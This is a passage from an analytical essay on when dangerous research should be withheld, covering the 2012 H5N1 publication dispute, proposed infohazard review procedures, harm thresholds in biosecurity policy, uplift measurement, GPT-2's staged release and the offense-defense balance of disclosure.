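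When NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March, it had revised papers, new unpublished data about the virus in nature and a classified security briefing. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions, though "not as currently written". The board wanted scientific clarifications first, and it said the paper should not include any further information that would help someone make a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals.

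The two sides disagreed mainly about whether the mutations in the papers produced a virus that was both dangerous and able to spread through the air. The majority thought they did not, so nobody could soon misuse them. The minority thought that Fouchier's altered virus spread through the air and appeared to be as dangerous as the original. The majority also expected the data to help health officials recognise worrying strains, and feared that withholding it would damage international cooperation. The minority replied that the virus might evolve differently in nature, and that watching for the laboratory's mutations could distract officials from more important ones.

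The first, unanimous vote is an example of shared error, or at least of shared evidence. All the members had judged the danger from the same two manuscripts, so any wrong impression these gave could have misled everyone. Their agreement was therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions. Once they had more evidence, a third of the voting members still opposed publishing Fouchier's results. The later vote looks less decisive but better reflects the real uncertainty.

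### Complaints about the second vote

Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against Fouchier's paper, thought NIH had biased the meeting. His leaked letter said the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). CIDRAP News belongs to the research centre Osterholm directed, but Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* quotes the same words.

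Osterholm's most serious complaint was that the experts who told the board how easily others could repeat the work did similar research, so the board's advice would affect their careers. He also called the security briefing one of the most incomplete he had heard, because it ignored the danger of irresponsible scientists copying the experiments in unsafe laboratories. He reported that Fouchier had told the meeting about a further mutation, not in the paper, that made it easier to produce a virus that spread between ferrets, and the board would soon face the same question again.

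In CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*, Amy Patterson of NIH denied the charge and said the agenda was meant only to produce a rigorous discussion. She said the members had received a draft on 21 March and that her staff could find no comments on it from Osterholm. Her reply answers the suggestion of a hidden plan better than it answers the point about the experts. People can give slanted advice without anyone intending it, and a board that depends on specialists in a small field will often hear from people with something to gain.

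The Scientist reported that the NIH director and the health secretary accepted the board's recommendation on 20 April. But neither had clear authority over a paper that Fouchier had written in Rotterdam, and another government was already involved.

### A licence to publish

On 7 March the Dutch health minister told parliament that sending detailed information about the virus outside the European Union required an export permit, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012). Submitting the paper to an American journal would need one. Van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, says the American controversy had surprised the Dutch government and that it saw the permit as its only available instrument.

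Fouchier applied for the export permit under protest. If he had published without it, he might have faced up to six years in prison and a $102,000 fine, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). The government granted the permit in April, and *Science* published his paper in June, after *Nature* had published Kawaoka's.

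The Erasmus Medical Center went to court over whether the state could demand a permit for such a paper. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, but in mid-2015 an appeal court annulled that ruling because the centre had received its permit and so had no case to bring. This left the question open. The government told parliament, in a document in Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch official record, that the appeal court's decision left its export controls in place. Van der Bruggen still found the legal basis unclear.

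Export control came closest to option 5 in this case. It had real penalties, which NSABB lacked, but it was triggered by sending information abroad, and the Dutch government had no established board to weigh the science. It also covered only one of the two papers, so if the Netherlands had refused permission, Kawaoka could still have published similar findings from Wisconsin. Bostrom and colleagues warn that obeying national laws only moves the unilateralist's curse up to the level of countries, where the most permissive government decides for everyone. WHO was the natural body to prevent this, but according to *Antipodal Biosecurity*, a comparison of American and Australian oversight, WHO avoided any suggestion of taking on more responsibility and left the matter to states.

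The journals waited for months at the request of a board with no power over them, and the board changed its advice when it received new evidence, so the dispute doesn't show that review boards are useless. But the board had to start with finished manuscripts. *One Study, Two Paths*, an article on the 2012 policy, notes that it is virtually impossible to control the spread of a paper once someone has written it. NSABB's members drew the same lesson and asked for earlier review.

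### What each decider stands to gain

Osterholm's complaint applies well beyond virology, since nearly everyone who knows enough to judge a result has a stake in whether it is published. Authors want credit, and Miller and Selgelid point out that scientists are under pressure to publish and probably value scientific progress more than other people do. An author can therefore sincerely underestimate a danger.

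A company may also have commercial reasons to withhold research. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Current and former staff said the company had introduced stricter vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Some said it was most reluctant to release ideas that competitors could use, or results that made its Gemini models look worse than rival systems. The company replied that its policies preserved researchers' ability to publish and contribute to the field.

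DeepMind reportedly adopted these rules for competitive reasons, but a bad motive doesn't make the delay harmful. Someone who fears faster AI progress might welcome the six-month embargo because it keeps new methods from rival laboratories. However, DeepMind can use the methods in the meantime, so its own progress need not slow. A firm that wants to protect its products also has a reason to hide evidence that they are unsafe, which is the research that outsiders most need to see.

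To judge whether a company withholds papers for safety or for profit, outsiders could look at how much the policy hurts its business. Keeping a valuable training method secret costs a company little and may earn it a great deal. Publishing an embarrassing safety failure, or giving up a profitable line of research because it seems dangerous, is better evidence of concern for the public. Outsiders cannot make this comparison without a record of what the company withheld and why.

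Government agencies have mixed interests too. NIH funded both bird flu projects, and its staff then planned the meeting that reconsidered them. The agency that advised on secrecy for the 2026 cryptography findings also breaks foreign codes. A decision-maker who is more independent of the researcher may have closer ties to someone else with a stake in the decision.

The conflict of interest in AI safety circles is harder to see because it needn't involve money. People who have built their careers on the belief that AI may cause a catastrophe will find it hard to judge whether a particular result is harmless. All four outsiders Conjecture suggested consulting were alignment researchers. They might have been excellent at spotting dangers that an ordinary engineer would miss, but they were less likely to notice when keeping a result secret served no purpose.

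*The dual use of research ethics committees* argues that professional self-governance is not enough to protect biosecurity, but acknowledges that state control can threaten academic freedom. If no single decider is neutral, a sensible panel would include people with conflicting interests, such as an author who wants to publish and a security specialist who wants to prevent misuse, because they will at least tend to make different mistakes.

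### Navaie's review committee

In July 2026, Navaie also proposed a procedure for choosing among the four levels of disclosure, which describe how much to release. Whenever researchers wanted to withhold something from an AI safety study, they would convene an infohazard review committee with at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer not involved in the study, and an outside expert in the subject.

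The committee would complete and sign a form with five parts:

1. Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale.
2. How plausible this is and how much harm it would do.
3. Whether redaction, restricted access or another precaution would reduce the risk.
4. Which of the four levels of disclosure applies.
5. A date or condition for reconsidering the decision.

Any missing part is by itself a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log would then record the level of disclosure, the kinds of material withheld, the date for reconsideration and the committee members' names. Anyone could challenge the restriction, the choice of members or a failure to lift the restriction on time. A new committee would hear the challenge, and at least half of its members would have had no part in the first decision.

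The proposal combines the two traditions well. Like the infohazard view, it has no fixed list of dangerous subjects, so it can deal with a hazard nobody anticipated. It takes written criteria, reviewers outside the team and a record from DURC. Its date for reconsideration resembles the deadline in coordinated disclosure. Outsiders would have much more to question than they did at Conjecture, where the chief executive served as infohazard coordinator.

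The main weakness of Navaie's procedure is that the committee meets only when someone wants to withhold research. A researcher who wrongly believes a paper is safe can publish it without consulting anyone. DURC review, by contrast, did not depend on whether the scientist was worried. Navaie designed the procedure to stop researchers from using infohazards as an excuse for secrecy, and it may do that, but it does not address the unilateralist's curse. If ten laboratories make the same harmful discovery, any one of them can still misjudge it and publish.

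The membership rules are also weaker in companies. Where the relevant knowledge is proprietary, a company's own safety team may replace the outside expert. A named outsider is required only for more important safety claims, such as the claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic failure. For claims used to justify releasing a system, Navaie requires a standing committee with recorded minutes. The requirements therefore get stricter as others rely more on a claim, but that reliance is a poor guide to how dangerous the underlying material is. An early, speculative paper on interpretability might contain an insight that greatly speeds up capabilities research, yet a company could review it without any outsider because its safety claims are modest.

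Navaie doesn't say how the three-member committee should vote. Suppose each member has an independent 10 percent chance of judging harmful material safe. If two members can impose a restriction, the committee wrongly releases the material about 3 percent of the time. If all three must agree to restrict it, the committee wrongly releases it 27 percent of the time. The lead researcher has asked for the restriction and is unlikely to vote against it, so in practice the result would depend on the other two.

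Naming the reviewers should make them more careful, since critics will know whom to blame if research is kept secret without good reason. But nobody has to sign a decision to publish, so the rule doesn't put the same pressure on reviewers to avoid publishing something dangerous. Outsiders may also struggle to challenge a decision to withhold research, because the log gives only a basic rationale and they cannot see the material. The new committee can see it, so the right of appeal is more useful than these limits suggest.

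The procedure is still untested. Navaie tried a scoring system for research practices on eight published alignment papers, but the trial did not involve the committee. In a separate pilot, none of ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its central claim. Finding qualified outsiders for every restriction would therefore be a large change for the field. Journals, funders or laboratories would have to require it, because no law does.

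A small change would help the committee prevent both kinds of error. It could let any member of a research team, or a journal's reviewer, refer a paper to it before publication, even if the lead author saw no danger. The paper would still be published unless a majority voted to restrict it within a fixed time, so that one nervous colleague could not block it alone. This procedure would miss a hazard that nobody on the team recognised, and a laboratory that had not adopted it could still publish the same result.

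## How much harm is enough?

A review committee needs a harm threshold as well as members and a voting rule. If five reviewers have different ideas of how much danger is too much, a majority vote only shows which idea is most common among them. The infohazard tradition and American biosecurity policy both offer short definitions of dangerous work, but these differ in how likely and how large the harm must be and how it must come about.

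| Test | Likelihood | Route to harm | Size of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information hazard | It "may" happen | True information spreads | Any |
| Exfohazard | Not stated | Information becomes widely known | Harm to society, of no stated size |
| DURC | Reviewers can reasonably anticipate the misuse | Someone directly misapplies the results | A significant threat with broad consequences |
| DGOF | A "substantial risk" of a dangerous outcome | Research changes a biological agent in one of seven ways | "Significant negative societal consequences" |

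Bostrom's test is the easiest to meet, since a slight chance of a slight harm is enough. *What are information hazards?*, the Convergence Analysis guide to his paper, is slightly stricter because it requires a specific reason to see a risk. Yudkowsky's "exfohazard" excludes purely private harms but also sets no minimum level of harm. Some people use the word for information they have already decided not to share, so it can't help them decide. A commenter in *publishing alignment research and infohazards*, an online discussion, explains it as a quicker way to say "information that should not be leaked".

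Under DURC, a project had to meet all three requirements in the table at once, so a likely but minor misuse didn't count.

The July 2026 policy is more explicit about likelihood. According to ASPR, research "has the potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would generally expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". The experts needn't be confident, but an outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't count. This definition helps determine which universities need a review entity and when researchers must stop and reassess their work. The "substantial risk" in the funding ban is presumably greater than a non-trivial one, but the policy doesn't define "substantial" or set a numerical threshold between the two.

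These phrases all concern the change to the germ. The policy requires only that the research "could" cause the resulting harm to society. Suppose two experiments each have a one in 10,000 chance of starting a pandemic. The first team will almost certainly make a virus more contagious, but the virus will almost certainly stay in the laboratory. The second team is very unlikely to make its virus more contagious, but a more contagious version would certainly escape. The ban could cover the first team and probably wouldn't cover the second, although both pose the same risk to the public.

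Harm short of a catastrophe can be enough. ASPR's examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses in an important farm commodity. Smaller effects on several sectors, such as tourism, fishing and health care, can also be enough when combined.

### Information hazards in the 2026 definition

ASPR defines significant negative societal consequences as an event with substantially negative effects on areas such as public health, the economy or national security. It says these effects "could include an information hazard", but doesn't define that term. Researchers must also consider "informational" and "epistemic" risks when they classify a proposal, and ASPR doesn't define those terms either.

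The policy lists information hazards among effects, which is odd because an information hazard in Bostrom's sense is a risk. If a risk counts as an effect, an experiment could qualify because it might create a risk that somebody later does harm. Almost any result about a dangerous germ creates some such risk, so the requirement of serious harm would exclude very little.

The effects must still be "substantially negative", so the phrase may mean only that serious harm can come from what people learn as well as from an escaped germ. On this narrower reading, the harm would have to be just as large as before.

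The narrower reading makes better sense of the policy, and it still changes some decisions. For example, the altered mousepox virus of 2001 threatened mice, not people, so a reviewer who considered only the risk of the virus escaping could conclude that it posed no serious threat to society. If information hazards count, the reviewer would also have to consider what the work could teach someone about altering smallpox.

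*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis from 2016, lists the dangers that NSABB wanted the government to assess. One was "information risk", the possibility that published studies would help people with malicious aims. NSABB treated it as one item in an assessment of risks and benefits, but under the 2026 policy, an information hazard can help place an experiment in a category that the government refuses to fund.

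On either reading, the phrase concerns only the requirement of serious harm. The policy still doesn't cover AI papers, because a project must also risk changing a biological agent in one of the seven ways.

### Danger in itself and danger added

The genetic sequence of smallpox is already public, as Bostrom noted in 2011. Someone who judges information by its absolute danger would object to printing the sequence again, but someone who judges it by uplift would object much less, because a new copy adds almost nothing to what a terrorist can already find. The new copy could still be an attention hazard.

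Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a way to measure the uplift from an AI model. Some volunteers attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task using ordinary tools such as a search engine, while others also have the model. The model attempts the task alone as well, which shows whether the people contributed anything. The uplift is then a ratio:

*U* = performance with the model ÷ performance without it

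If 2 percent of the unaided volunteers succeed and 10 percent succeed with the model, the ratio *U* is 5. Vaccaro and colleagues give this as an example of the smallest effect that a safety study should be large enough to detect. If nobody succeeds unaided but some succeed with the model, *U* is infinite, which they would treat as a sign that the model needs the closest scrutiny. Researchers could test a paper the same way, by giving one group the paper and the other only the earlier literature.

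A reviewer can't set a harm threshold from the ratio alone, because a rise from one success in a million to five in a million gives the same *U* as a rise from 10 percent to 50 percent. They also need to estimate how many people would try and how much damage each success would do.

The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose each new model makes a novice's chance of success a fifth higher than with the previous public model. No single release comes near a fivefold uplift, but after ten releases the chance is about six times what it was at the start (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). A company that compares each model only with the one before could approve all ten. Vaccaro and colleagues avoid most of this problem by using conventional tools as the baseline. But their method may require a company to withhold a model that adds little to what its competitors have already released.

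### Direct and indirect harm

DURC's focus on direct misuse kept the number of reviews manageable. A virologist can reasonably consider what a stranger might do with a new virus, but can't predict how other scientists will build on the work over the next 20 years.

Harm from acceleration is nearly always indirect. A cheaper training method might let a company build a stronger model, attract investment, and use the money to build an even stronger model that nobody can control. Other people are involved at every step and could decide differently. If harm requires five more things to go wrong, each with a 50 percent chance, the chance that all five do is about 3 percent.

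The physics behind the atomic bomb, Bostrom's main example of a development hazard, caused harm indirectly. He thinks the early physicists had some excuse for not worrying about this, but that scientists today have much less because they know what happened. But the same physics also led to transistors and medical scanners, and withholding it would have prevented those too. A reviewer who counts indirect harm also has to count indirect benefits, and can rarely estimate either.

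### Small chances of catastrophe

A reviewer can also multiply the size of a harm by its probability to get its expected value. A paper with a 10 percent chance of causing an attack that kills 100 people has an expected toll of ten deaths, while one with a one in a million chance of causing the death of all eight billion people has an expected toll of 8,000. By this standard the second paper is far worse, although almost nobody would expect it to do any harm. Bostrom reasons similarly when he writes that threats to humanity's existence can deserve substantial concern even if they are very unlikely and very remote.

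One objection is that nobody can tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-billion chance, and at one in a billion the expected toll falls to eight deaths. The paper might also have a tiny chance of preventing the same catastrophe, particularly if it is about AI safety. The reviewer then has to compare two guesses, and a small error in either can reverse the answer.

A fixed category avoids these calculations. Under the 2014 DURC policy, a committee decided whether a project belonged to the category before weighing its risks and benefits. Reviewers could agree that a project belonged without agreeing on the probability of a pandemic, but they would never weigh a danger that the category left out.

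A badly chosen category can leave out much of the expected harm. In 2022 NSABB proposed extending review beyond pathogens with a high fatality rate. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) pointed out that Covid kills only a small share of the people it infects but is so contagious that it devastated the world. A disease that infects a billion people and kills one in 200 of them causes five million deaths, while one that infects 1,000 people and kills half of them causes 500.

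Even people who worry about very small chances of harm still need a cut-off. To keep its policy practical, Conjecture's guidance relaxes its strict rule and lets staff discuss an idea without treating it as secret if the idea helps alignment and has only a very small chance of advancing capabilities.

### One AI paper and two biological projects

Suppose a team studying how language models store facts notices that part of the usual training computation is wasted. Leaving it out cuts the cost of training by a fifth without making the model worse. The team wants to publish its findings about stored facts and describe the saving in an appendix.

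The paper is an information hazard by Bostrom's definition, since it may help someone build a dangerous system sooner. Whether it is an exfohazard depends on what a person believes about AI. People who think progress is already too fast would say society is worse off if every company learns of the saving. Others would welcome cheaper AI. Conjecture's staff would not need to settle this, because the company's list of presumed infohazards includes new techniques for training networks faster.

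Millidge's four conditions are harder to apply. The saving is new and probably matters more than a typical conference paper, but the team would have to show that it works on very large models. The findings about stored facts are also useful for safety, so the whole paper fails his condition that an infohazard have no safety value. The appendix alone might meet that condition. The team could then publish the paper without it, but this would help only if readers couldn't work out the saving from the rest.

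DURC's definition would not cover the paper even if the definition weren't restricted to biology, because nobody could directly misuse the saving. A criminal who can't afford $100 million to train a model can't afford $80 million either, so the uplift for most wrongdoers is close to zero. The DGOF rules don't cover the paper either, because it involves no biological agent. Among the official-style tests, only Grinbaum and Adomaitis's broad criteria for language models would cover it.

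Suppose a laboratory alters an animal coronavirus so that it can infect a new species. This could be an information hazard and an exfohazard, but Conjecture's policy doesn't apply because it covers only work that could speed up AGI. The experiment would probably have met the general definition of DURC, but the 2014 list included no coronavirus, so only the separate 2017 rules might have required a review. The 2026 policy bars the government from funding the work if it could seriously harm society.

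Finally, suppose another team trains a model to design versions of the same coronavirus that escape immunity. The team never handles a virus and plans to release the model's weights. Anyone could use them, though turning a design into a working virus would still take considerable skill. The 2026 policy normally exempts the project because it is purely computational. Zimmer and Mueller reported in 2022 that NSABB had discussed software that could find ways to make a pathogen spread faster, so the government had known about this kind of risk for years.

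| Test | AI paper with a cheaper training method | Altered coronavirus | Model that designs coronavirus variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information hazard | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exfohazard | Yes, for people who fear acceleration | Yes, if others could repeat and misuse it | Yes, if others could make the designs |
| Conjecture's list | Yes | No | No |
| General definition of DURC | No | Probably | Arguably |
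| DURC rules of 2014 | No | No, because the virus was not listed | No, for the same reason |
| DGOF rules of 2026 | No | Yes, if it could seriously harm society | No, until someone proposes to make a variant |
| Uplift for a wrongdoer | Almost none | Depends on skill and on what is already published | Unknown until someone measures it |

A person looking for exfohazards starts with a feared disaster and considers whether the information brings it closer, so any kind of paper can qualify. A DURC or DGOF reviewer first checks whether the work is a particular kind of biological research, and so will never consider how much harm the cheaper training method could do.

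### Missing and unclear criteria

One reader of Conjecture's policy complained that it described a process but gave little help with deciding what to keep secret, when the reader wanted to know whether to treat a particular idea as an infohazard, and why. Apart from its five examples, the policy seemed to leave this to the project leader and the coordinator. Conjecture had promised to write better guidelines for assigning levels of secrecy after trying out the policy for some months. The published version still contains this promise, without the guidelines.

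Biologists have criteria but disagree about how to apply them. Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026) note in *Discerning dangerous gain of function* that NIH's policy office and NIH-funded researchers have reportedly struggled to apply the seven outcomes consistently. A reviewer has to understand how a particular germ causes disease, then predict how a change would affect it in a living host. This problem predates the July 2026 policy, in which ASM and others found ambiguities.

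Godbold and colleagues also searched for papers that used the phrase "gain of function" in the title or abstract. They found about 20,100, most of them about mutations in human genes. Judged by the seven outcomes, only 145 appeared to concern dangerous research, and 59 of those were reviews or commentaries. Much of the research that fit the outcomes never used the phrase, so an administrator who searched for it would find thousands of harmless papers and miss many relevant ones.

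Relying on human judgement is also difficult, because reviewers can disagree about how much harm is enough. In one experiment, researchers gave baker's yeast a gene from a disease-causing fungus, which let the yeast cross a laboratory model of the blood-brain barrier. Godbold and colleagues count this as dangerous gain-of-function research. The yeast did acquire a harmful ability, but it is hard to see how it could seriously harm society. A reviewer who gave more weight to the requirement of serious harm to society could reasonably disagree.

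Other critics think the criteria are too narrow. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* that AI systems can produce new protein designs and genetic sequences that rules about particular pathogens don't cover. A policy can have both faults. Reviewers may argue over whether the yeast qualifies, even though the design model is more worrying and clearly exempt.

### Scoring preprints with a language model

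Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a language model could apply dual-use criteria to a large number of papers. They collected 52,713 preprints (papers posted before peer review) that appeared on the biology server bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025. A keyword search for dangerous agents and related terms reduced these to 2,361. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 read the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent.

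The model scored each preprint three times, from 0 to 5, on 17 criteria. Nine concerned DURC, three concerned pandemic pathogens, and the researchers wrote the other five to identify sensitive practical details. They flagged the 232 preprints (23.2 percent) that averaged at least 3 on at least one criterion. Of these, 114 met at least one DURC criterion.

The 23.2 percent applies only to papers that the keyword search had selected. If the same share of all 2,361 qualified, the flagged papers would make up about 1 percent of the original collection.

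Sharma and colleagues measured reliability by comparing the model's three sets of scores using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The values ranged from 0.33 to just under the 0.80 usually expected for firm conclusions. Eight of the 17 criteria reached roughly 0.67, a common minimum for tentative conclusions. The model was least consistent about ways to make or acquire an agent and about details relevant to weapons, the criteria that matter most for deciding whether someone could directly misapply a paper.

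The model's agreement with itself also doesn't show that its scores were right, since no experts scored the same papers. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the preprints an average of 0.19 across all the criteria, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1, so the share flagged would probably depend heavily on the choice of model. GPT-4.1's scores did at least vary with the subject, as random biology preprints without the keywords scored close to zero.

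The instructions may have led the model to score studies too high. They include a sample answer that gives 4 out of 5 for altered host range to a study comparing how H5N1 strains from humans, cattle and a mountain lion spread among hamsters. But comparing existing strains doesn't alter them, so the study would not obviously meet the DURC or DGOF criterion of that name.

Sharma and colleagues stress that they measured what information is available, not anyone's ability to misuse it, so their scores do not measure uplift. The method is too unreliable for deciding which papers to withhold, but it would be more useful for choosing which papers a biosafety committee should read first, which is one of the uses they suggest.

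### A threshold for acceleration

The most useful measure of harm from acceleration is probably how much sooner a dangerous system would arrive if a paper were published. With the cheaper training method, a company could do 25 percent more training for the same money. If other improvements already halve the cost of reaching a given level of ability every year, the method would equal just under four months of ordinary progress. If they instead cut the cost to a sixth every year, it would equal about six and a half weeks.

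These rates are only illustrations, and the calculation assumes that every leading company adopts the method and none already has it. If the others would have discovered it within a month anyway, publication would give them the saving a month early and have little effect after that. A usable threshold would therefore need estimates of four things:

1. How much the method saves on the largest models, since many techniques that work on small ones fail at scale.
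2. How many developers already use it, and how soon the rest would find it.
3. How far the saving would bring forward the systems that people fear.
4. How much the same paper would speed up safety research.

The team could measure the saving only by doing expensive capabilities research. They would find it harder to learn what other developers already know, because companies keep their best methods secret. Reviewers could look at how quickly separate laboratories have made the same discoveries in the past, but they would still be guessing about this discovery.

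Someone would also have to decide how much acceleration is too much. If the limit were one week per paper, 100 papers that each brought dangerous systems three days closer would all pass, though together they could bring those systems almost ten months closer. Uplift has a weaker version of this problem. A limit on total acceleration would avoid it, but no author could tell how much of that limit other laboratories had already used.

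Leake and Millidge have each proposed part of such a threshold. Leake would compare how much a paper helps capabilities with how much it helps alignment, without explaining how to measure either. Millidge's four conditions come closer because they set a minimum, the contribution of a typical NeurIPS paper. But neither proposal gives a figure in weeks or training costs, so two people could apply Millidge's conditions to the same appendix and still disagree about whether a saving of one fifth is too much to publish.

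## Does withholding work, and what does it cost?

Withholding a result does the most good while nobody else has it. How long that lasts is partly an empirical question, and the language model GPT-2 is one well-documented case in AI.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of fairly fluent text. The company published a paper and a small version but withheld the largest one, fearing that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It then released larger versions over nine months. Its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that the time between releases let researchers study the risks and benefits as the models grew.

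| Month of 2019 | Parameters in OpenAI's release | What other developers did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Began trying to reproduce the full model |
| May | 355 million | Announced a similar model, Grover, and held back its large versions |
| August | 774 million | Published a copy of the largest GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | Had already released larger models |

By its August release, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had yet released a full-size model, and some were deliberately withholding theirs. Hugging Face decided not to release the large version, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a version of its own model about as big as those already available. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, Connor Leahy announced that he had copied GPT-2 and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI. He then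 changed his mind. Three years later, he was running Conjecture's infohazard policy.

This restraint ended within days of the August release, when Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, published the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 made at Brown University. They argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to reproduce, yet two master's students with no experience of language modelling had reproduced it. OpenAI had already withheld its largest model for about six months. It continued to withhold it for about two more, partly to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

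A staged release can fail much faster. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights. Solaiman notes that the weights leaked after 12 days.

OpenAI's partners used the delay to study the model. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text out of 10. The largest model scored 6.91, against 6.72 for the version before it, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release it. But the 355-million-parameter version had scored 6.07, so the total increase since May was more than four times the increase between the last two versions. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed they could retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

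When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The delay may have prevented some misuse, or the model's output may have been too incoherent to be useful to criminals. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely as such models improved, and it admitted that it couldn't see every threat. Nobody could compare what happened in 2019 with what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February. The case therefore shows how long one model stayed exclusive, but it provides very little evidence that the delay prevented harm.

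Some people at the time thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, answered such doubts by arguing that the field would need many examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if it had none, somebody would have to create them.

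### How long an advantage lasts now

The Brown students used about $50,000 worth of computing. A leading model now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, yet the measured gap between closed and open-weight models is still only months. In December 2026 the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and the best American one about six months behind. In October the research group Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

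These figures measure how long open-weight models take to reach similar scores, not how long a particular method stays secret. A developer may reach the same score with a different method or by training on a closed model's answers. The figures also leave out models that companies have not released, some of which are stronger. For misuse, though, the scores may matter more than the method. If a company refuses to let criminals use a capable model, the criminals may be able to download a comparable one within a year, unless its developers have removed the dangerous abilities.

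The history of reasoning models comes closer to showing how quickly a method spreads. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, and kept the details of its training private. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with comparable scores, along with its weights and a description of its training. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training on answers from OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek may not have discovered the method entirely independently. DeepSeek had also learned from OpenAI's announcement that the general approach worked, as Bostrom would have predicted.

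Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have helped each other less when they separately found weaknesses in internet cryptography in 2026. But they have withheld the exact dates, so outsiders can't tell whether the discoveries were days or months apart. The two companies also had similar tools and expertise, so their discoveries suggest that a leading laboratory can expect its closest rivals to catch up, but are weaker evidence of what a criminal group could do.

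All this evidence is biased towards short intervals, because the record omits secrets that nobody has rediscovered and secrets that a second laboratory found and also kept quiet. The known cases can show that some secrets last only months, but not that most do. They also show that preventing leaks, the subject of Conjecture's arithmetic, isn't enough, because rediscovery can end a secret even if nobody talks.

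### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to use such evidence. They accept that publishing research can help both the people who would misuse it and those who protect against misuse. Publication helps attackers little if they would have found the result anyway, and it helps defenders a lot if the result lets them develop an effective fix and distribute it easily. The balance therefore varies between fields, and Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against assuming that disclosure favours defence in AI because it often does in computer security.

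A simple calculation shows how the conditions interact. Suppose a flaw would cause 100 units of damage if attackers knew about it and nobody had protected themselves. Let *q* be the chance that attackers find it without help, and *f* the share of the damage that a repair would prevent after publication. If defenders can make no repair without the publication, then:

- withholding leads to expected damage of 100*q*;
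- publishing leads to damage of 100(1 − *f*).

Publishing is better when *f* is greater than 1 − *q*. If attackers have a 60 percent chance of finding the flaw themselves, a repair needs to prevent more than 40 percent of the damage.

| Result (all figures invented) | Attackers find it anyway (*q*) | Damage a repair prevents (*f*) | Damage if withheld | Damage if published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
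| Flaw in a program that updates itself | 60% | 80% | 60 | 20 |
| Flaw in a common door lock | 60% | 10% | 60 | 90 |
| Way to make a virus more contagious | 5% | 30% | 5 | 70 |

The program and the lock differ only in how easily the fix can be distributed. A locksmith may know how to fix the lock, but someone has to visit every door. The calculation leaves out coordinated disclosure, which can work better than either publishing or withholding by giving defenders the information first.

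Research on AI misuse falls at several points in this table. A trick that defeats a hosted chatbot's safeguards resembles the flaw in the program, because the company can change the model for every user at once. The same trick used on an open-weight model is closer to the lock, because people who have downloaded the weights can keep using the old copy.

Machine-written propaganda is harder still to defend against, because it targets the reader's judgement. One possible defence is detection software, and OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the largest GPT-2's output. Suppose it also wrongly flagged 5 percent of human writing, and that one article in 100 came from a machine. Only about 16 percent of the flagged articles would then be machine-written. OpenAI thought a detector in real use would probably need an accuracy of at least 99.9 percent. It released the full model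 partly to help researchers build better detectors, since training on a larger model's output made detection more reliable. It also released its own detector, and conceded that this would help people evade it. Both releases helped attackers and defenders, and nobody measured which side gained more.

### A method that speeds up everyone

Shevlane and Dafoe mainly discuss deliberate misuse. An appendix extends their framework to unintended harms, but they leave out structural risks, which arise when a technology changes the conditions everyone acts under, for instance by making companies compete harder. Acceleration is largely a structural risk, so applying their reasoning to it goes beyond what they covered.

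There is no repair for a cheaper way to train powerful AI, so *f* is zero, and withholding the method only keeps it from rivals until they find it themselves. Even a four-month delay could matter a great deal if the method is important and the delay comes just before somebody builds a dangerous system. It matters much less if safety researchers have no particular use for the time.

The speed of rediscovery also limits how much harm repeated publication can do, so many small accelerations don't always accumulate. Suppose rivals would find each of a laboratory's methods within six months of its discovery. If the laboratory publishes them all immediately for ten years, its rivals end up at most six months further ahead than they would have been, because they would have found the older methods themselves.

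The delays can add up if rivals need one method before they can look for the next, or if they have too few researchers to search for several at once. Both are probably true to some extent, so six months is too low a limit on the total delay for a long series of linked discoveries. Leake's worry about small contributions applies most to such a series, and least to separate tricks that any good engineering team would find.

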